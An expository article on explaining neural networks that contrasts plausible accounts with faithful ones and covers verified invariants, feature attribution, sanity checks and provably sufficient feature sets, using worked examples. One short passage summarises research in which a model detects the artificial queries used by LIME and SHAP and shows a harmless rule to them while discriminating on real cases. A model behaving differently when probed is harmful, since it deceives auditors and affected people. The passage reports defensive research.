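# Proved properties and plausible accounts as explanations of neural networks

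## Two standards for explaining a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. No programmer chooses the weights one by one, so a network that analyzes X-rays or helps a drone avoid collisions comes without a statement of why it produces its outputs. An explanation of a network is a proposed reason for its outputs, for one input or for many.

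Researchers judge explanations of neural networks by two standards. Under one, an explanation is good if it makes sense to the people who read it and agrees with the examples they try. The other comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves software correct. Under this standard, an explanation must be a precise statement about the network that a computer has verified for every input in a specified set. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other, even when the network has only two inputs.

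### A network small enough to compute by hand

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a sequence of layers from input to output and never loop back. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is *on* for a given input if its output is above zero, and *off* if it is zero.

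Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a ReLU network with inputs x1 and x2, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no added constants. With the letters a to d for the hidden neurons, it computes:

- a = max(0, x1 − x2) and b = max(0, x1 + x2)
- c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)
- y1 = c − d and y2 = d − c

The network predicts class 1 when y1 is greater than y2. For the input (1, −1), a is 2, b is 0, c is 1 and d is 0 (the sum is −1). The outputs are 1 and −1, so the prediction is class 1. For (1, 0), a and b are both 1, c is 0.3 and d is 0. The outputs are 0.3 and −0.3, so the prediction is also class 1.

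The rule "if neuron a is on, the network predicts class 1" is false, but it is a short and plausible explanation of these two predictions. It fits both cases, since a is on each time. It also has a plausible mechanism, because a measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and feeds with a positive weight into c, the neuron that favours class 1.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The one-neuron rule is a *post-hoc* explanation, one derived from a network after training. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such explanations with intrinsic ones, which the designer builds into the model's architecture, as in a decision tree. Post-hoc methods suit the networks that companies buy and use, but they can produce satisfying explanations with no guarantee that these match the network's computation.

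*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave an early warning that plausible explanations can be false. In one example, one model chose actions in a game while another learned to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. The descriptions could sound right and still misrepresent how the first model chose. Lipton saw the same problem in admissions officers, who credit "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that often rest on prejudice.

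A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They complained that researchers mostly relied on recognizing a good explanation when they saw one, and they proposed more rigorous tests: experts using the explanation in their real work, lay people doing simplified tasks, or a formal proxy such as the number of features used. Even the proxy was supposed to be validated first by experiments on people. All of these tests ultimately measure whether an explanation works for its reader.

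Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that such tests conflate. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. To show that usefulness is no evidence of faithfulness, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for each prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need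 the explanation. They add that confusing the two properties would do harm if, for example, a judge read a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

The distinction applies directly to the explanations that language models now write of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes these self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and observes that evaluators generally score plausibility by how closely an explanation matches a human-written one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same doubt about tools that describe a model's internal state in prose. A description saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news reads very well but may be wrong about the model.

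Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility because nobody has a separate record of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on assumptions that researchers seldom stated, such as that two models with the same predictions must reason alike, or that similar decisions on similar inputs must have similar reasons. Researchers have still not settled on a common test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight of the tests and argues that "faithfulness" refers to an incompletely specified relation between model and explanation. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

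Jacovi and Goldberg also noted that one bad case is enough to show that an explanation method is unfaithful, while proving it faithful could require checking the entire input space. Since an explanation leaves out some of what the model does, they expected every method to have bad cases, and they proposed grading faithfulness by degree instead of requiring it outright. This is a strong argument against any short account of a whole network, but a weaker one against a claim that asserts one thing about one region of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves suggest assessing faithfulness region by region. Program verification has a long-established way to write down claims of that kind.

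### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R in his 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. It means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P is the *precondition*, and R, which describes the result, is now usually called the *postcondition*.

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and r + 5q equals 17 at every stage. For any x and y, each pass lowers r by y and raises yq by y, so r + yq stays equal to x. When the loop stops, r is also less than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

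The statement x = r + yq is a *loop invariant* because the program's opening steps make it true and each pass through the loop leaves it true. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), who give these two conditions in *Loop invariants*, also report the view that nobody can understand a loop without knowing its invariant. Hoare had thought that a proof would probably help in explaining "not only what is happening but why". The idea that a proved property could serve as an explanation is therefore much older than the networks people now apply it to.

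A feed-forward network has no loop, so "invariant" needs a wider meaning. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, used "program invariant" for any property that is true at a given point in a program, including preconditions and postconditions. Gopinath and colleagues apply this usage to networks, describing their properties as "invariance" properties of the special form "precondition implies postcondition". An invariant of a network is thus a property of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". The set is the *domain* of the claim. No quantity has to stay constant the way r + yq does. A *verified invariant* is one that a checker has proved.

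### What a verified claim has to name

Every such claim has four parts: the object checked, the domain, the property and the checker.

The formulas for a network and the software that runs it are not quite the same function, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round at nearly every step. This difference has affected the rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for programs that verify networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), explains that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. In principle, two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, if one program proved the original property and another refuted a slightly loosened version of it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the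 domain, and they ran the network on it in one fixed version of the reference software. A counterexample whose output qualifies only to within 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a rival's proof. The organisers concede that, for inputs extremely close to the boundary, the verdict can still depend on how the software computes.

The domain is the set X of inputs that the claim covers, and the property is a set Y of acceptable outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes the problem as "x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y", where f is the network. In its standard example, X contains every input within a distance ε of a known image, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct label scores highest. A proof of this shows that no disturbance up to size ε changes the label. The proof does not cover disturbances even slightly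 larger than ε, or a different image.

The checker is usually a *verifier*, a program that takes the network, X and Y and tries to determine whether the implication holds. Verifiers can have bugs. To catch them, ACT, a University of New South Wales entry in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with the bounds that the verifier computed.

### Proof, counterexample, unknown

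A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the domain for which the property fails) or "unknown". Any of the three can occur for the small network.

For the one-neuron rule, the domain is every input with x1 − x2 > 0, the condition for a to be on, and the property is y1 > y2. Gopinath and colleagues list five inputs for this network, and one of them refutes the rule:

| Input | a, b | c, d | y1, y2 | Class 1? |
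|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | yes |
| (1, −1) | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, −0.3 | yes |
| (4, 3) | 1, 7 | 0, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.2 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 | −0.1, 0.1 | no |

At (4, 3) neuron a is on, but b is seven times as large. The input to c is 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.9, so c is off. The input to d is −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, so d is on and the network does not predict class 1. The account of the mechanism left out b. When a is on, the network predicts class 1 only if b is less than 2.5 times a, so the rule fails wherever x2 is at least 3/7 of x1 but below x1. These inputs cover about 12 per cent of the directions in which a is on. A person who tested the rule on ten random directions from that set would have a better than one in four chance of seeing no failure.

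Adding a second condition makes the claim true. If a is on *and* b is off, the network predicts class 1. Neuron b is off exactly when x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so the domain is every input with x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. In this domain, a = x1 − x2 and b = 0. The sum going into c is 0.5(x1 − x2), which is positive, and the sum going into d is −0.5(x1 − x2), which is negative, so c = 0.5(x1 − x2) and d = 0. The outputs are y1 = 0.5(x1 − x2) and y2 = −0.5(x1 − x2), so y1 is greater than y2. This proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the domain because it doesn't depend on a particular one. Both conditions are necessary. Without "b is off", (4, 3) is a counterexample. Without "a is on", (−1, 0) is one, because every neuron is off there and the outputs tie at zero.

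A verifier that reasons with approximations may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, and it then returns "unknown". For example, the network predicts class 1 for every input with x1 between 0.75 and 1.25 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, but a simple verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron cannot prove this. It finds that a and b both lie between 0.5 and 1.5. In the worst combination, a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the sum going into c is −0.05, so the verifier cannot rule out that c is off and the outputs tie. No input produces that combination, because the sum equals 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2, which never falls below 0.05 in this box of inputs. A finer analysis, such as one that cuts the box into small enough pieces, would find the proof. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which is why verifiers accept loose bounds like these for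 speed.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. Usage varies a little, though. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats a false counterexample as a failure of soundness. For anyone relying on a proof, soundness matters far more than completeness, because an incomplete verifier wastes time, whereas an unsound one can certify the one-neuron rule. VNN-COMP's scoring reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

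### Agreement on examples and agreement on a set

Nimmer and Ernst found patterns in ordinary software that held in every test but not in general. They ran Daikon, a tool that monitors a program during its tests and reports every pattern that never failed, and passed the patterns to ESC/Java, a checker that tries to prove them for all executions. On a small program for handling disjoint sets, the checker could express 82 of the patterns and proved 80. The other two were coincidences. One, a claim about the second-to-last element of a list, held only because no test joined that element to the set of the last one. Nimmer and Ernst call Daikon's output "likely invariants", and the one-neuron rule was also a likely invariant after its first two inputs. Many accounts of language models have the same status. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that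 researchers usually test the readable networks that stand in for parts of a model only on clean data.

Testing more examples can support a claim about proportions if the examples are drawn at random from a known distribution. For large networks, Gopinath and colleagues suggest falling back on the claim that, among inputs that meet the precondition, the postcondition holds with at least a stated probability. For directions drawn evenly from those in which a is on, the one-neuron rule passes at a threshold of 85 per cent. Testing every input would prove the property, but even two 32-bit inputs allow about 18 billion billion combinations.

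The proved rule gives a sufficient condition for class 1, but it does not cover every input that the network assigns to class 1. For example, it does not apply to (1, 0), where b is on, although the network predicts class 1 there.

The evidence for the one-neuron rule was that the prediction is class 1 at two inputs, (1, 0) and (1, −1). The two-neuron rule is a universal statement that y1 > y2 for all x in X, so it implies that y1 > y2 at each example in X. When X is infinite, no finite list of examples implies the universal statement, and a single input such as (4, 3) can refute it.

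## Feature attribution and what its scores guarantee

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by scoring how much each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, mattered. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on the foundations of the field, reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Attribution was the most popular kind, reported by 70.6 per cent of them.

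Unlike the two-neuron rule for the small network, a list of scores has no property to check and no domain in which to look for counterexamples. What the scores guarantee depends on how the method computes them.

### From one prediction to a list of scores

Gradient saliency, the simplest method, scores each feature by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. This is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For an image classifier, a program computes this rate for every pixel and displays the results as a heatmap.

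Gradients can give no credit to a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for the output of 1.

Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x and averages the gradient along the way. The score of feature i is

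IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

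1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random pieces missing, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with a small number of pieces to the model's outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

LIME finds the formula g that minimizes L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g). L is the squared error between g and the model f on randomly altered copies of the input x, weighted by π_x, and Ω penalizes complicated formulas. Because the copies are random, a second run can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

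SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team. A value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With N the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

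This is the change that feature i makes when it joins, averaged over every order in which the features could join. One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that is 0 without symptoms, 5 with either fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms there are two orders:

- If fever joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, and cough then lowers it to 2. Fever contributes 5 and cough −3.
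- If cough joins first, cough contributes 5 and fever −3.

Each symptom's average is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two averages add up to the patient's score of 2.

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, so SHAP software usually estimates the values. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME with weights that lead to the Shapley values. Other weights can give a formula that is wrong even for the input being explained. For example, with equal weights on the four combinations of symptoms, the best linear fit is 2, plus 1 for fever, plus 1 for cough, which incorrectly gives the patient a score of 4.

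### What the axioms imply about other inputs

The theoretical case for integrated gradients and SHAP rests on axioms, which are properties that the method provably has for every network. The main ones are:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
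- *Dummy*: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues for completeness on the grounds that it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only method using a single path from baseline to input that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a slightly different list of properties. The two methods can give different scores for the same function. For min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit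 to x1, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

These axioms guarantee properties of the attribution method, but none of them is an invariant of the network. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the network's outputs at two inputs, x and x′. Linearity and implementation invariance relate one network's scores to another's.

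The small network from the previous section shows how much this leaves open. These are the scores of x1 and x2 for the output y1, with baseline (0, 0):

| Input | y1 | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3, −0.7 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
| (4, 3) | −0.2 | 0.4, −0.6 | 1.6, −1.8 | 0.65, −0.85 |

At (4, 3), the integrated gradients scores and the Shapley values both add up to −0.2, but the individual scores differ by a factor of more than two. At (1, 0), both methods give x2 a score of zero because x2 already has its baseline value. Raising x2 to 0.75 makes the network predict class 2, so a reader who took the zero to mean that x2 is irrelevant to this prediction would be wrong. The gradient of −0.7 does indicate that x2 matters, although strictly it describes only very small changes.

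The sign of an attribution score can also be misleading. In the sickness example, fever and cough each have a positive attribution score, but curing either one raises the patient's sickness score from 2 to 5.

The axioms also leave some choices to the user. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five, including the baseline, the path and the value function, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For SHAP, the value function matters most. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but the two features are equal in all the data and average 0. At x1 = x2 = 1, one version of SHAP replaces a missing feature with random values from the data, which gives scores of 1 and 0. Another version uses only values that fit the features still present. Knowing x2 then reveals x1, so each feature scores ½, even though the model never uses x2. The first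 version describes the model, while the second partly describes the data. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting these choices along with the scores.

### Plausibility as the test

For a large network, nobody has a list of correct scores to check a method's scores against. Agreement between methods is only a partial substitute, because they may all give the same wrong explanation, as Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* Researchers have therefore often relied on human judgement.

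Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide the credit for a sickness score between two symptoms, and to divide a cash prize among three players when only the best player's result counted. SHAP matched the workers' most common answers much better than the rival methods did. The workers knew the whole function, which makes this a better test than judging a heatmap by eye. But it measured only what people consider a fair division of credit, since the workers didn't have to predict what would happen if the patient's cough went away.

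For images, a common check is whether the heatmap falls inside a box that an annotator drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a network may also use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. A heatmap that correctly highlights the leaf would then score poorly, and one that wrongly highlights only the butterfly would score well. Such checks are still common. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1 per cent of respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5 per cent had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

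Ribeiro and colleagues designed a better test with people by planting the right answer in advance. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In another test, on simple classifiers that used at most ten features per prediction, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. These results are good evidence that attribution can expose a crude fault, but weaker evidence about deep networks, where the true features are unknown and may interact in complicated ways.

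### Randomizing the weights

In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that people can badly misjudge a heatmap by eye. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers, including the large network Inception v3, with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. If a heatmap stays the same while the randomization destroys everything the network has learned, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

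Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed because its heatmaps did not change even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided BackProp, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline remained because the formula multiplies the average gradient by x − x′, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces images strikingly similar to some heatmaps.

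A second test trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorized these labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply, argued that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its tasks, each picture contained two objects, and only one determined the label. Guided BackProp passed the test on these tasks: it highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. This result weakens the case for rejecting a method outright because it failed the original test. However, passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights. Researchers now use the test routinely. For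 example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier.

### Removing the features with the highest scores

Another way to test an attribution is to delete the features with the highest scores and see how far the network's accuracy falls. But deletion creates inputs unlike any in the training data, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was 76.68 per cent accurate on intact ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information remained, and the first network had failed mainly because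 the images were unfamiliar.

The remove-and-retrain test deletes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images and trains new networks on the result. It was applied to 18 ways of computing scores on three image collections, with five new networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp all did worse than random scores, because deleting the pixels they ranked highest hurt accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients performed poorly on smaller images, and remarked that satisfying the axioms had not helped.

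Retraining produces new networks, which are not the one that the scores were meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about which ones the original network uses. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, a correct attribution will rank that one first. Deleting it does no harm, because a new network can learn from the other, so the correct attribution scores poorly. The test may also favour smooth heatmaps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), simply blurring a method's heatmaps raised its result to the level of the best methods. Rankings from deletion tests therefore deserve caution, since the tests use either the original network on unfamiliar inputs or a different network on familiar ones.

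LIME and SHAP have the same problem built in, because they query the model on artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked both methods with a model that discriminates on real cases but detects the artificial queries and applies a harmless rule to them. The explanation then shows the harmless rule, so it can be accurate on the artificial inputs and false on every real case. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, including *SHLIME*.

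### The impossibility theorems

These experiments leave open whether a better method could pass. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved a limit for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

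The theorem concerns a user who knows a feature's score at some input and wants to know how the model responds when the feature moves a little. The user might be a loan applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help. Suppose there are two candidate behaviours, rising and falling, and the user has some rule for guessing between them from the scores. Let the rule's *specificity* be its worst chance of a right answer over all models with the first behaviour, and its *sensitivity* the same for the second. Then

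specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores already achieves equality, so in this worst-case sense the scores add nothing.

Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then forces the feature's score to equal F(1) − F(0). One such model is F(x) = x. Another rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the feature's score is 1 in both. Yet raising x above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models with many features can also share a score and respond differently near the input. For any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its score.

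The proof needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range of changes in question. Second, the set of possible models must include models that combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

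Later papers have misstated the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem does not show that trained networks behave this badly. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests were a hard setting because they treated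 single pixels as features, and few people read a heatmap one pixel at a time.

Several uses of attribution survive the theorem:

- If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour.
- If the question is about a sufficiently small change, the gradient answers it.
- If the user only wants to divide the difference between two outputs among the features, completeness delivers exactly that. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where the amounts should add up.
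- If the scores merely suggest what to investigate, as with the snow behind the wolves, a direct experiment can follow.

For questions about a model's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a real response to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

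Caraker and colleagues proved their own theorem about retraining and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from model to model unless it reports some features as tied. In 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, retraining with a different random seed changed the ranking of features. Averaging over 25 or more models reduced the reversals to below 1 per cent but produced ties. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP still computes the correct Shapley values for each model. The instability matters when someone reads the ranking as a fact about the world, as a lender does when telling an applicant that income was the main reason for a refusal.

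Attribution extends to language models by treating each word, or the vector of numbers that represents it, as a feature. It has the same limits there. The impossibility theorem can apply because the vectors vary continuously, and a sentence with words missing may differ from the model's training data as much as a photograph with grey patches differs from an image model's.

Research has partly moved away from feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 18 per cent concerned attribution, compared with 31 per cent for concept-based explanations and 19 per cent for the study of networks' internal mechanisms. In a survey of 34 users of explanation methods in general, 44.1 per cent said the methods had helped significantly and 32.4 per cent said moderately, but 44.1 per cent also named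 not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a main difficulty.

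## Input features that provably fix a prediction

A *sufficient feature set*, or abductive explanation, is a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take within the domain. A verifier can prove or refute such an explanation, unlike a list of attribution scores. The precondition is that an input matches the explained input on the chosen features, and the postcondition is that the network makes the same prediction for both.

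### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Let f be the network, v the input and c = f(v) the prediction. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every x in the domain: x_i = v_i for all i in S implies f(x) = c

In the unbounded form of the definition, the features outside S can take any values that the input format allows. In the bounded form, they must stay within a radius ε of their values in v. If the network outputs a number instead of a class, f(x) only has to stay within a tolerance δ of f(v).

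The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for *subset-minimal* sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any one feature. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set C of features such that some input in the domain differs from v only in C and gets a different prediction.

In the small two-input network, the features sufficient to fix a prediction change with the domain. At (1, 0) the network predicts class 1. If each input can move by up to 0.25, the prediction never changes, so the empty set is sufficient. With a radius of 0.75, holding x2 at 0 is enough, because the network then predicts class 1 for every positive x1. Holding x1 at 1 is not enough, because x2 = 0.75 gives class 2. Over the whole plane, only the two features together are sufficient. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both gave x2 a score of zero at this input, yet x2 is the only feature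 in the explanation with a radius of 0.75.

### Prime implicants and the deletion algorithm

The idea comes from Boolean logic, where a minimal combination of conditions that forces a formula to be true is called a *prime implicant*. Electrical engineers have long used prime implicants to simplify circuits. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses prime implicants to explain predictions. One example is a classifier that decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), entrance exam passed (E) and good grades (G). The classifier works with probabilities, but its decisions follow a simple rule. It admits applicants who have W and G; W, F and E; or F, E and G, and rejects everyone else.

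Shih and colleagues first compiled the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same answer for every input. Explanations are then quick to compute, but the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided compilation by writing a neural network as a set of constraints and calling a solver for one input at a time. Their deletion algorithm starts with every feature held at its value and goes through them in some order:

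1. Free the next feature, along with those already dropped.
2. Run the solver to see whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it cannot, drop the feature for good. If it can, hold the feature again and keep it in the explanation.

For an applicant with all four features, the order W, F, E, G gives this run:

| Feature freed | Features still held | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | F, E, G | proof | drop W |
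| F | E, G | counterexample: an applicant with only E and G | keep F |
| E | F, G | counterexample: an applicant with only F and G | keep E |
| G | F, E | counterexample: an applicant with only F and E | keep G |

The explanation is {F, E, G}. One pass is enough, because a feature that the algorithm could not free earlier cannot be freed later, when more of the other features vary. The result does depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. With the order F, E, W, G, it frees F and E and returns {W, G}.

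Both sets are subset-minimal, but only {W, G} is the smallest.

### Hitting sets and the smallest explanation

This applicant has three minimal sufficient sets, {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. The five contrastive sets are {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}. Losing both features in any of these pairs leads to rejection, but losing a single feature, or F and E together, does not.

Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise someone could hold the sufficient set fixed while changing the contrastive one, and the prediction would have to both stay the same and change. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. For example, {W, G} hits all five pairs, and neither W nor G does so alone. Ignatiev's *Towards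 Trustable Explainable AI* traces this kind of duality to 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

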